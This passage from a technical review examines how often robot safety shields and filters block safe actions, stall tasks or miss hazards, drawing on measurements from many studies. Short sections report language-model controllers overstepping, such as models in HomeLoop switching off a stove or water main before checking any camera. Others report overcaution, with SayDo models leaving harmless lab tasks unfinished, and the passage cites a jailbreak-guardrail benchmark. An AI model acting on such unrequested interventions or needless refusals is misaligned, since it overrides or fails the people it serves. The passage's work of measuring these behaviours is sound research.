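| Hazardous chunks | 32 | 146 |

Safe-Guard caught 82% of the hazardous chunks and blocked 5.3% of the safe ones. But only 1.8% of all proposed chunks were hazardous, so 78% of its rejections were needless. Shan and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The base-rate effect is even clearer in a version of Safe-Guard trained from scratch. On a test set in which 45% of the chunks were hazardous, it caught 92.5% of the hazardous chunks and flagged 8.1% of the safe ones, so about a tenth of its flags were false. When the same network guarded the policy in simulation, about 80% of its rejections were needless, far more than one would expect from the test-set result.

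The 78% figure probably does not amount to over-blocking on these tasks. It works out to 1.3 needless rejections per trial, and in a smaller run each false alarm caused a retreat of 1.4 seconds on average. The policy succeeded in 81.8% of trials with Safe-Guard and 78.5% without it. The same figures would be much harder to accept on a task where a pause ruins the work.

The 5.3% rate for safe chunks in simulation is not interchangeable with the 5% rate for control layouts on the real arm, because each trial contains many chunks. The simulated trials averaged 24 chunks, and if every safe chunk had an independent 5.3% chance of rejection, 73% of trials with 24 safe chunks would include at least one false alarm. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower that figure. The tasks and the version of the network also differed between simulation and the real arm.

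Replay can miss harm that appears later, because a replayed chunk lasts only about a second. A hazard still occurred in 39 trials under Safe-Guard, and Shan and colleagues traced 12 of these to an earlier chunk that Safe-Guard had accepted, such as one that set an object down badly. Replay labels such a chunk "safe", so if a shield rejected it, the rejection would count as needless, even though it could have been needed under the definition based on the maximal safe set.

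Whether a rejection counts as needed also depends on the threshold for an event. In these replays, any unintended contact above 0.005 newton-seconds counts as an event, including light grazes. A separate benchmark in the same work ignores contacts with a total impulse below 1 newton-second. With that higher threshold, some of the 146 rejections counted as needed could have been counted as needless, even though the robot's behaviour would have been the same.

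Researchers can also test whether a shield rejects the right actions, without labelling each one, by comparing it with a baseline that rejects the same share of chunks at random. In 80 simulated trials with randomized scenes, hazards occurred in 27.5% of trials with no shield, 25.0% with random rejection and 10.0% with Safe-Guard. A perfect detector, which used the replays to reject exactly the hazardous chunks, reduced this to 3.8%. Random rejection therefore helped very little, and Safe-Guard performed far better than chance. Random rejection is also easy to run on a physical robot, provided the hazards are mild enough to let happen.

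Replay is harder on hardware. A real arm can't return to exactly the same state, and replaying its log in a simulator introduces the simulator's errors in friction and geometry. All the replays here were of simulated trials.

### A more exact shield, or a person

Engineers can instead check a physical robot's log against a slower, more exact shield. The robot runs its fast shield during the trial, and afterwards the engineers feed the same states and proposed actions to the exact one. For the delivery robot with the pessimistic brake model, an offline check with measured brakes would pass many of the actions that its own shield stopped between 1.1 and 0.6 m from the doorway.

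If the exact shield is sound, every override of an action it would have allowed is needless. The other overrides could be needed or needless, because the exact shield may itself be somewhat conservative. The comparison therefore gives a lower bound on the number of needless overrides.

The bound fails if the reference shield misses some kinds of hazard. Shan and colleagues tested a geometric check that used the simulator's true object shapes. At the same rejection rate as Safe-Guard, it cut the trials with contact hazards from 52 to 11 out of 400, but the trials in which an object lost its support only fell from 56 to 49. Geometry is of little use in predicting whether a grip will hold. If this check were the reference, an override that correctly stopped a mug from slipping would often count as needless.

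*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) gives its filter deliberately wrong distances but scores hazards using the true geometry. With a position error of 20 mm, twice the filter's margin, the filter still cut the hazard rate from 26.9% to 9.4%. Task success fell from 44.3% to 37.5%, and interventions rose. These results measure the combined effect of the filter and its bad data, but they don't show which interventions were needless.

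People can also judge whether an override was needed. Two annotators who watched 300 random recordings from the *WAtcher* data agreed with the automatic labels on 95.7% of them, and most of the disagreements were about light grazes. On recordings that the automatic rules had left ambiguous, agreement between the annotators and a language model was lower, at 88%. In all these recordings the robot had carried out the action, so the annotators could see the result. Someone reviewing an override sees the video stop at the crucial moment and has to guess what would have happened next, so the 98% agreement between the observers of the real arm doesn't carry over to that task.

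### Shields that check whole plans

In some robots, a language model turns a request in ordinary language into a list of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, inspect the table", and the shield checks the steps before the robot moves. An action here is a step or a whole plan, so one override can cancel an entire errand.

An early example is the "safety chip" in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023). Users write rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic, and experts check the formulas. An automaton then tests each proposed step. If a step breaks a rule, the planner receives an explanation and proposes another step. In one example, a robot has to deliver a book from the bedside table, but a rule requires it to visit the bookshelf before going to the table. The safety chip therefore blocks the robot from walking straight to the table.

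That walk isn't dangerous, but the override is needed under the written rule. Whether anybody wanted the rule is a separate question. If the shield knows the state of the world correctly, the automaton decides exactly whether a step breaks a formula, so any needless override must come from the formulas. Yang and colleagues measured this in a simulated household where every task was achievable under its rules. The planner succeeded in 98% of trials in each of two sets of tasks when experts had checked the formulas, and in 76% and 88% when they hadn't. Yang and colleagues attributed the drop to mistranslated rules. The share of safe trials also fell, from 100% to 84% and 94%.

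They then tried the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, with two tasks and up to ten rules. It succeeded in 98% of trials and broke no rule. But experts had checked all the formulas, so the hardware test excluded the source of error that had caused a 10-to-22-point drop in simulation. They didn't report how many harmless steps the shield blocked. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task, and the system correctly aborted.

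*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a shield that does not rely on experts. The designer supplies general rules to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot explores, a second language model applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes formulas such as "never go to region 1". This model is not given the user's request, and it is instructed not to be "too conservative". An automaton checks the robot's plan against the formulas.

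Ravichandran and colleagues tested ten safe requests on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot, with and without RoboGuard. The robot completed all ten both times, so the test found no wrongly blocked request. But the requests were easy. The indoor ones they list include inspecting a plant, counting chairs and checking whether a door is closed, and the one closest to a rule asks about water spilled near the electronics. Counting completed requests can also miss needless blocks, because a planner can work around a block and still finish.

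Two extra simulated scenarios had harder safe requests, such as going to triage injured people after a disaster, and RoboGuard again didn't reduce performance. But the designers had adapted the rules to each scenario. The disaster robot had no privacy rule, and the construction robot had no rule against hazardous areas. Leaving those rules in would have tested whether RoboGuard can distinguish a justified exception from a violation.

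Some shields can defer a command as well as pass or block it. SafeGate, introduced in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), checks a command before the robot plans anything and can defer to the user. Asking "Is the coffee for a small child?" delays the user by a few seconds. But if SafeGate finds a hazard for which it has no template, it defers until somebody writes one, which amounts to a refusal for the person waiting. A results table should therefore count deferrals of safe commands separately from passes and overrides, and split them by whether the user can resolve them on the spot.

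Rejecting a plan as a whole can hide needless blocking. If a shield rejects a request that combines a legitimate errand with a forbidden one, the rejection counts as a needed override and the lost errand goes unrecorded. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested such mixed requests. RoboGuard and two other guards accepted or rejected each request in full, and their success rates dropped to between 16% and 20%, partly because they blocked legitimate errands and partly because they let harmful plans pass. The paper's own method, which can keep the legitimate part, refused none of 40 purely safe instructions.

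A shield's false-alarm rate also depends on what it reads. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a guard model called Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks when it ran at the perception stage and on 18.4% when it read the finished plan, probably because action verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. A second guard, EMBGuard, had a false-alarm rate of 26.8% when it read only the text of the plan and 18.1% when it also received the robot's camera image. Adding the image raised the share of safe tasks completed from 45% to 51%, compared with 62% with no guard.

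The result probably depends more on how closely the safe requests resemble dangerous ones than on any of this. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested a check that asks a language model, GPT-6 Astra, whether it would carry out an instruction, given camera frames from a real robot arm. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones, such as putting a banana, rather than chocolate, on the cat's platter. Grover ran the check on recorded frames, not in a live control loop.

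*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used closer look-alikes in simulation, such as sterile medium in place of a bacterial culture. The same model controlled the robot, with no separate shield, and left 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished. In many of these, it stopped to ask which waste container to use for harmless laboratory liquids. But across the six models in the study, 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks followed a failed robot skill, for instance because an object was out of reach. An unfinished control trial therefore isn't automatically a needless block, and the log has to record why the robot stopped.

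*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes scenes that keep the warning sign but remove the danger. In its simulated home, an overheating pan, a fire, somebody cooking dinner or a faulty sensor can set off the same smoke alarm. Among the failed runs of six models, more than twice as many included a forbidden intervention as included a missed one. Several models switched off the stove or the water main before checking any camera. These models operated the home rather than shielding another policy, but the same scenes would be demanding control trials for a shield.

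## Is a shield that blocks less more permissive, or only less safe?

Most shields have a strictness setting. For the delivery robot, it is the margin in front of the doorway. For a shield that scores risk, it is the score at which the shield intervenes, and for the robot hand of Chuang and colleagues, it is a weight on the size of the corrections. Loosening this setting can halve the intervention rate without improving the shield. An intervention rate therefore describes a shield at only one setting, and a lower rate could mean a better shield or just a laxer setting.

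### The strictness curve

The curve plots the share of safe actions that the shield blocks, on the vertical axis, against the share of hazards that it misses, on the horizontal axis. Both shares come from the two-by-two table of passes and overrides. An engineer runs the shield over the same labelled actions at, say, ten settings and plots one point for each. A shield that blocks everything is in the top left corner, and a shield that blocks nothing is in the bottom right. A useful shield's curve lies below the straight line between those corners, which is the line that rejecting actions at random would give. For example, a shield that rejects 30% of all actions at random blocks 30% of the safe ones and misses 70% of the hazards.

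Making a shield more or less strict only moves it along its trade-off curve between blocking safe actions and missing hazards. Better sensors or a more exact model can lower the whole curve, so that the shield blocks fewer safe actions while missing the same share of hazards. Shields should therefore be compared at an equal miss rate.

Comparing shields at an equal setting doesn't work, because the same number can mean different things in different shields. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* gives an example from simulation. A robot arm carries a conductive object past a battery and can short-circuit it by bringing the object close to both terminals at once. One rule rejects an action only if the object would come near both terminals, and another rejects it if the object would come near either. With a 5 mm margin for both rules, a hazard occurred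 in 31.2% of episodes under the both-terminals rule and in 8.0% under the either-terminal rule. Nearly all of the either-terminal rule's apparent advantage came from the margin. With margins of 20 mm for the both-terminals rule and 10 mm for the either-terminal rule, the hazard rate was 1.6% under each, and task success was 42.7% and 44.3%, respectively.

Testing too few settings can also mislead. When the terminals were closer together, a combination of the two rules seemed to improve task success by 2.4 percentage points. But the experimenters had tested the either-terminal rule only at margins of 5 and 10 mm. When they added margins in between, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, which chance could easily explain.

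The backup action also has to stay the same. With the both-terminals rule at 20 mm, the filter rejected 2.0% of steps when the backup moved the object away from the terminals and 20.6% when the arm held still. This is presumably because an arm that holds still gets the same bad proposal at the next step.

### A threshold on risk

The probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues, which date from 2018, have an explicit dial $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For each available action, a program computes the probability of an accident over the next several steps, assuming that the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows action $a$ if

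$$\delta\cdot \text{risk}(a)\le \min_{a'}\text{risk}(a').$$

At $\delta=1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta=0$ it blocks nothing. At $\delta=0.5$ an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. A relative limit like this always leaves the robot at least one action, whereas an absolute limit can leave it none. But if the safest action carries no risk, as stopping might for the delivery robot, any $\delta$ above 0 blocks every action that carries some risk, however small.

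The shield keeps the risks in a lookup table, so $\delta$ can change while the robot runs. Jansen and colleagues propose "iterative weakening", in which the shield lowers $\delta$ a little when the robot stops making progress and restores the old value once progress resumes. This can get a robot moving again but accepts more risk, so the log should record $\delta$ at every step. They tested the shields on Pac-Man and simulated warehouse forklifts, not on physical robots.

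Heck and colleagues later pointed out that such a shield doesn't limit the total risk. In one of their examples, the safest course carries a 10% risk of an accident, and the robot faces two choices in a row. At each choice, the riskier option brings the risk to 19% if the robot chooses the safest option from then on. With $\delta=0.5$ the limit is 20%, so the shield allows the riskier option both times, even though a policy that takes it twice has a 27.1% risk.

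Their remedy is to track the total. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through logged decisions one at a time, allowing each if the worst policy it would then let through still meets the limit. The process converges on what they call a saturated shield, which cannot allow anything more without becoming less safe than the limit permits. There are usually many saturated shields. In the example with two corridors and two shortcuts, one allows the left shortcut and another allows the right.

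### Calibrating on recorded accidents

All of this needs a model with every state and its probabilities, which nobody has for a robot arm that works from camera images. Shields for such robots usually rely on a learned risk score. An engineer can't set the threshold at "5% risk", because the scores may be far from the true probabilities. Conformal calibration avoids this problem by choosing the threshold from recorded hazards.

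Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used it on a real Franka arm. The arm tips an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and the shield is meant to prevent spills. The shield relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a given series of actions.

1. Record hazards that the training didn't use. Kim and colleagues let the arm spill rice 50 times with no shield and noted the chunk of actions that caused each spill.
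2. Score each of them. The score is the highest spill probability that the model predicted during the chunk.
3. Choose a target miss rate, here 12%, and multiply it by the number of hazards plus one. This gives 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, rounded down to 6, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest score.
4. From then on, block every chunk that scores at or above the threshold.

If a new spill is of the same kind as the 50 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The shield misses it only if it ranks among the lowest six, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%.

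Kim and colleagues built one shield that used only a camera and another that also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Calibration set the threshold at 0.02 for the camera-only shield and 0.24 for the one with touch. They then tested each shield in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one. Each shield allowed spills in 7 of its 50 full-bottle trials. With the empty bottle, where every override is needless, the camera-only shield allowed 9 of 50 pours and the shield with touch allowed 30.

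This hardware comparison is unusually clean. The miss rates were equal, and the 95% confidence intervals for the empty bottle (9–32% and 45–73%) don't overlap. The difference comes from the information available to each shield, because a camera can't see through an opaque bottle. The camera-only shield stopped 86% of the full bottles and 82% of the empty ones, so it was hardly better than random rejection. Trials with only full bottles would have shown identical intervention rates for the two shields. At a shared threshold of 0.24, the camera-only shield would have looked permissive, but it would have accepted more than half of the chunks that caused spills.

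The guarantee is narrower than "this shield misses 12% of hazards":

- It says nothing about safe actions. A badly trained score gets the same limit on misses as a good one, and typically blocks more safe actions.
- It is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 50 spills, the true miss rate of one finished shield can easily be four or five percentage points off.
- It covers one hazard at a time. At a 2% miss rate, a policy that proposes 35 hazards has about even odds of getting at least one through, if the misses are independent.
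- It holds only if new hazards resemble the recorded ones. Rice says little about water.

Strict targets also need many recorded hazards, at least 99 for a target of 1% and at least 999 for 0.1%. Engineers could spill rice 999 times, though it would be tedious. For the doorway rule, they would have to use dummies or a simulator, and those hazards might not resemble the real ones.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested a shield at two calibration levels on a Franka arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. The user gives the shield an image of an outcome to avoid, such as objects in a forbidden part of the table. The shield measures how closely the scene resembles that image, and the calibration level determines how close is too close. The team replayed 15 action sequences at each level, 10% and 1%. The shield kept the objects out of the forbidden region at both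 levels, but at 1% it intervened earlier and kept them farther away. Calibration can therefore adjust the shield's caution on a real arm, at least in this task. However, the paper shows the result only as drawn paths, with no count of blocked actions or finished sweeps, so readers can't tell how much the extra caution interfered with the sweeping.

Their numerical comparison of thresholds comes from a simulated car. It reports "false positive rates" of 14.5%, 11.1% and 8.2% for three thresholds, set for failure zones with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m respectively. The precision and recall in the same table imply that "positive" covers roughly 80 to 90% of all states, which must be the safe ones, so these rates are the shares of unsafe states that the shield accepted. The share of safe states it rejected rose from 1.4% to 3.4% across the three thresholds. The three points don't form a strictness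 curve, because the definition of a hazard changes from one to the next.

Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the similarity measure, but the shield acts on a separate learned function that predicts how similar the scene will become later. They prove that the threshold carries over to this function if it is exact, and they assume that its errors are small.

### Three shields at the same miss rate

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three shield designs in simulation at an equal miss rate. In each episode, a planner steers a ball to a goal through a U-shaped maze with an obstacle somewhere in it. An action is a series of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the obstacle during the pushes or the braking that follows. When the shield blocks an action, the ball brakes.

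A world model compresses the camera images and the ball's position and speed into a list of numbers, called a latent, which the planner uses. The three shields use the same kind of small risk classifier but give it different inputs. The "planner latent" comes from a world model trained without safety labels, and the "joint latent" comes from one that also learned to predict those labels. The "separate encoder" is an extra network trained only on the safety labels. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each shield on 598 hazards with a target miss rate of 2%.

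| | No shield | Planner latent | Joint latent | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | – | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards missed, block only | – | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions blocked | – | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes with a wall contact | 37% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes with a block contact | 11% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The percentages for missed hazards and blocked safe actions come from logged random actions, and the rest come from 150 episodes with the planner in control. The goal percentages use only 109 of those episodes because the block made the goal unreachable in the others.

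At the same miss rate, the separate encoder blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two designs, and the planner reached as many goals as with no shield. Mootz and colleagues also repeated the calibration at other targets, which gives a strictness curve for each design. The entries are safe actions blocked:

| Target miss rate | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
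| Planner latent | 66.8% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Joint latent | 64.3% | 42.7% | 31.8% | 19.6% | 10.9% | 4.2% |
| Separate encoder | 28.0% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 4.4% |

The planner-latent shield blocks 10.5% of safe actions at a 10% target, while the separate encoder blocks 16.1% at a 2% target. The planner-latent shield is only less safe in this comparison, not more permissive, though the two blocking rates alone would suggest otherwise. The choice of target also matters, because the designs differ greatly at 0.2% and not at all at 20%. A test at only a lax target would have found no difference.

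Shields with the same overall miss rate can differ dangerously in which hazards they miss. The planner-latent shield missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, and its overall miss rate stayed below 2% only because the block caused few of the hazards. Mootz and colleagues checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The planner-latent shield made the same decision in both scenes of every pair because the latent held practically no information about the block. It overrode the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116, so it made 484 needless overrides and missed 116 hazards. The separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs. Anyone who calibrates a shield on a mixture of hazards should report the miss rate for each kind.

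The separate encoder, the best design, also had the most wall contacts of the three, in about nine of 150 episodes (6%). This is probably partly because it less often left the ball stranded, with neither a goal nor a contact, and a ball that has stopped doesn't hit walls. Among episodes with a reachable goal, the ball was stranded in 22% with the separate encoder, compared with 61% and 68% with the shields on the planner and joint latents. Stranding can't be the whole explanation, because a reference shield that read the block's true position from the simulator stranded the ball just as rarely but had wall contacts in only 3% of episodes. With numbers this small, though, the difference between 6% and 3% could be chance. The 2% limit doesn't resolve this, because the calibration used random actions and a planner proposes different ones.

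The reference shield also blocked 25.9% of the safe logged actions, clearly more than the separate encoder, but the planner still reached 74% of its goals with it. So the share of safe actions a shield blocks in a log of random actions is only a rough guide to how much it will hinder a task. For the separate encoder, the planner test used a different classifier, which blocked 19.4% of the safe logged actions. The study covers one maze and one world model, with a single training run each for the planner and joint latents.

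### A lower bound from the log

No threshold can help if a safe action and a hazard look identical to the shield, as the full and empty bottles did to the camera. Mootz and colleagues measure how often this happens with a quantity they call overlap. Latents are continuous, so two logged moments almost never match exactly. They therefore sort similar latents and similar actions into cells, and count the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. (A transition is one logged action with its outcome.) If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, then

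$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose that cells A, B and C hold 40, 30 and 30 safe transitions, and that all the hazards are in B. A shield that makes one decision per cell must block B to block every hazard in the log, so it also blocks the 30 safe transitions there. It therefore blocks at least 30% of the safe transitions. Blocking only B blocks exactly 30%, so this bound is tight. The same argument works in general, because the shield must block every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe transitions in it, and needn't block any other cell.

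With 100 groups of latents and 9 groups of actions, the overlap was 96–97% for the planner latent, 94–96% for the joint latent and 44–46% for the separate encoder. The order matches the main result, in which the separate encoder blocked least.

However, the overlap depends heavily on how the cells are drawn. If B is split in two and all the hazards fall into a part with 5 of the safe transitions, the overlap drops from 30% to 5%, with the same latent and the same log. Merging everything into one cell raises it to 100%, and giving every transition its own cell lowers it to 0. In the maze, going from 50 groups of latents to 200 lowered the overlap from 52–54% to 37% for the separate encoder and from 97–100% to 84–86% for the planner latent. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap each time, so the ranking is less sensitive to the choice of cells than the values are.

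The bound also does not apply to the shields that Mootz and colleagues ran. Their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell, and the calibration lets them miss some hazards, so the planner-latent shield could block only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. Even a shield that makes one decision per cell is free of misses only on the log that defined its cells. With the separate encoder, such a shield missed 1.1–1.3% of the hazards in new data and blocked 42–44% of the safe actions.

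## When does a shield stall the task?

A parked delivery robot obeys the doorway rule, because a safety rule only specifies what must never happen. Delivering the parcel is a liveness requirement, meaning something that must eventually happen, and most shields don't include one. The winning region and the maximal safe set encode only safety, so a shield can keep the robot inside them forever even if the robot never delivers the parcel.

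Standing still isn't always safe. A four-legged robot can't pause halfway through a jump, and in a crowd people may walk into a parked robot. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) simulated a wheeled service robot among ten pedestrians. A stop rule set the robot's forward speed to zero whenever the estimated time to a collision fell below a threshold. Without the rule, 17.4% of episodes ended in a collision with a pedestrian and 0.4% in a timeout. A threshold of 0.5 seconds reduced collisions slightly, to 16.4%. A stricter threshold of 2 seconds raised collisions to 30.9% and timeouts to 14.0%. The simulated pedestrians steered around the robot but never slowed down for it, and Malmir and colleagues expect a temporary stop to be the safer failure among real people.

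### How a robot gets stuck

In the simplest case, a shield stalls the task because it finds no action it can permit. There may be no such action, as in the "stuck states" that imperfect sensing can create, or the software may fail to find one that exists, and the log looks the same either way.

A robot can also get stuck when the shield permits many actions, if the policy keeps choosing commands that the shield cancels. Suppose the goal lies straight behind a long flat wall and the policy always steers directly at the goal. A projecting shield removes the part of the command that points into the wall and keeps the part that runs along it. The robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stops there, because the whole command now points into the wall. If something nudges it sideways, the policy steers it back. If the obstacle were a round pillar instead, a robot that arrived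 slightly off-centre would slide around it and continue to the goal.

Even a round obstacle can trap a robot if the controller is unsuitable. In a simulation in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), the filter created a resting point on the obstacle's edge, and trajectories from a whole region of starting positions converged to it. After the controller was trained together with the filter, every trajectory reached the goal. For linear controllers, training cannot remove all such resting points. At best, a single unstable one remains, and the slightest disturbance moves a robot off it.

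A shield can stall the task even while the robot keeps moving. If the shield turns the robot away from an obstacle and the policy turns it back towards the goal, the robot can repeat the same few movements until time runs out. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems and Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2026) lists such loops among the known side effects of barrier-based filters, along with unwanted resting points and unbounded trajectories.

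The last two causes lie in the shield's software. A backup action may never return control, for instance if it ends in a pause that only a person can lift. Or the safety check may fail on an unusual geometric state, so the shield cannot evaluate any action, including a retreat.

### The freezing robot

Roboticists described how robots stall in crowds long before learned policies became common. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. The paper is about planners, but a shield with the same pessimistic model of people would block the robot for the same reason.

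Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that planners stall in crowds mainly because their models leave out how people make room for others. Poor prediction can also stall a planner. If its uncertainty about each person grows with every second it looks ahead, the regions where people might be soon cover the whole room. But even a planner that knew every person's path exactly would find no gap in a group walking shoulder to shoulder.

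Trautman tested the idea in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall. At crowd densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled this cooperation performed about as well as a human driving the robot remotely. A planner without it behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, the robot expected nobody to make way, took a highly evasive route and hit a wall. An overcautious model of people can therefore make a robot less safe as well as slower.

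*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to join groups of pedestrians heading in a suitable direction and used a separate controller to avoid collisions. The robot did not freeze in any of 20 runs in a busy science museum, but that result is still compatible with a freezing rate of up to about 14%. A supervisor also had to hold a handle on the robot for it to drive, and visitors may give way more readily to a robot with a person beside it.

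### Counting stalls and timing holds

Every trial ends in success, in a safety failure or in neither, so the share that ends in neither is

$$R_{\text{neither}}=1-R_{\text{success}}-R_{\text{failure}}.$$

Subtracting the success and safety violation rates in a results table from 100% gives the share of trials that ended in neither. This share is an upper limit on the stall rate, the share of trials that ended this way because the robot stopped making progress. Other trials may have ended this way because the target was out of reach or the time limit was too short. Measuring the stall rate itself requires a test for progress, such as "less than 10 cm closer to the goal in the last 20 seconds", and the result depends on the distance and time chosen.

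Many studies use timeouts as a stand-in for stalls. Others count the time that the robot spends standing still, which can give a very different answer. Zhu and colleagues report both for several navigation methods in simulation. A classic collision-avoidance method called ORCA timed out in 23% of episodes, but the robot stood still in only 1.3% of time steps. Its average path was 40 m long, compared with 19 m for HiCrowd, so it was mostly wandering. A barrier-based shield can also defeat a test for zero speed. With the doorway barrier from earlier, a robot 0.8 m from an occupied doorway approaches it as

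$$h(t)=0.8\,e^{-t},$$

with $h$ in metres and $t$ in seconds. After five seconds it is 5 mm away and creeping forward at 5 mm per second. It has stalled without ever quite stopping.

Holds need their own statistics. The longest hold is the easiest to report. A fuller description is the hold-time distribution, which gives the share of holds that last longer than $t$ for every duration $t$. Weighting by time is also useful. If the holds last $d_1,\dots,d_n$, then

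$$W(t)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,d_j>t}d_j}{\sum_j d_j}$$

is the share of all hold time that falls in holds longer than $t$. The unweighted distribution gives a hold of 0.02 seconds the same importance as one of a minute, while $W$ weights each by its length.

Average time to completion is misleading if it covers only the trials that finished. Suppose eight deliveries take 40 seconds each and two reach a 180-second limit. The average is 40 seconds over the successes and 68 seconds if the two timeouts are counted at the limit. Even 68 seconds is too low, because those two deliveries would have taken longer than 180 seconds, by an unknown amount. Crashed trials should not enter the average with their short running times, because early crashes would then lower it.

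### 158 holds on a humanoid

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* reports holds on a physical robot in unusual detail. A human operator replaced the learned policy and moved the arms of a Unitree G1 through a virtual-reality headset, while the filter checked the commands at a nominal 50 Hz. The robot had a rigid tool on its right wrist and stood in front of two switches on a wall, neither live. The operator chose one switch as the target. The filter kept the tool at least 5 cm from the other switch and the walls, which it modelled as boxes fitted to images from the robot's head camera.

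The experiment had 12 rounds, six at each of two standing positions. In each round, the operator first worked the target switch, then deliberately provoked a needed override by pushing the tool towards the other, forbidden switch until the filter stopped it. The intervention rate was 8.45% at the first position and 26.78% at the second, probably in part because the tool started 28.5 cm from the forbidden switch's box at the first position and only 12.3 cm from it at the second.

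When these overrides happen matters more for the task than what share of commands they affect. At the first position, the filter modified no commands before the tool came closest to the target. At the second position, it modified 4, 46 and 583 commands before that point in three of the rounds. The 583 modified commands amount to almost 12 seconds of corrections while the operator was trying to do the task.

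In each cycle, the filter looks for a command that satisfies a linear approximation of its distance rule. It then computes the pose that the arm would reach and checks the exact distance there, first for the full step and then for a half, a quarter and an eighth of it. If nothing passes, the arm holds its position and the filter tries again in the next cycle. This happened 158 times:

| Summary of the 158 holds | Value |
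|---|---|
| Median | at most 0.04 s |
| Mean | at least 0.44 s |
| Second-longest hold | 8.74 s |
| Longest hold | 61.38 s |

Of these holds, 148 lasted at most two cycles, or 0.04 seconds, so judging by the median, nobody would notice the filter. The two longest holds alone raise the mean to 0.44 seconds, which is typical of neither the short holds nor the long ones. In the count, the minute-long hold is just one of 158 events. If the other eight holds lasted no more than half a second each, the two longest accounted for at least 87% of the total hold time.

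The 61-second hold began after the tool had moved past the edge of the box around the forbidden switch. The filter measures the gap between the tool and the box by looking for a direction that separates them. Past the edge, the closest such direction no longer separated the full boxes around the tool and the switch, so the geometry check rejected the state. Without valid geometry, the filter couldn't build its constraints, and it held the arm still regardless of the operator's commands. Because the arm hadn't moved, the next check failed for the same reason, and this repeated for 3,069 cycles until the operator requested a manual return to the starting pose. Replaying the logged poses through the same code reproduced the fault.

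That hold lasted 61 seconds, until a person ended it. The software had no timeout or automatic recovery, so a robot working alone could have stayed on hold indefinitely.

In the 8.74-second hold, the geometry was valid. For 361 cycles, the filter found commands that satisfied the linear approximation, but the exact check rejected them at all four step sizes, probably because the approximation allowed steps that the exact rule did not. At 50 Hz, 361 cycles would take 7.2 seconds, so the control loop was probably running slow, which is a good reason to time holds in seconds rather than cycles.

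Solver statistics did not reveal either problem. All 180 calls to the optimisation solver succeeded, taking about half a millisecond on average, and none ran during the two long holds. The breakdown of filter activity excludes cycles without a candidate command, so it omitted all 3,069 cycles of the longest hold.

The results table lists the task as done in both rounds with long holds. In the round with the 61-second hold, the operator had probably already worked the target switch, because the fault occurred next to the other switch. Two of the 12 rounds ended in neither success nor a safety failure. In those two, the filter never held the arm for longer than 0.07 seconds, and the operator blamed the arm's reach.

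The 158 holds also leave out a second type of waiting. If the tool was at the boundary and the operator kept pushing inwards, the arm returned to its starting pose and stayed there until the operator recalibrated it and gave an explicit command to resume. This happened 17 times. The designers intended this pause to stop an unchanged command from pushing the tool back to the boundary, but on an autonomous robot the same design would end the task. These pauses are also holds by the definition used here, but the study doesn't give their lengths.

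In simulation, the complete method finished all nine runs safely and without a hold. The exact geometry and joint positions may explain this. The task may also explain it, because the robot pressed a button with one finger and the scripted inputs didn't include a deliberate push towards the wrong device. When the experimenters removed the constraints on the finger's direction of motion, three of nine runs failed to press the button. In two of these, the arm held because the solver found no permitted command for more than 900 cycles. The third missed the press without a hold, so counting holds would not have revealed this failure.

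### Rules that demand progress

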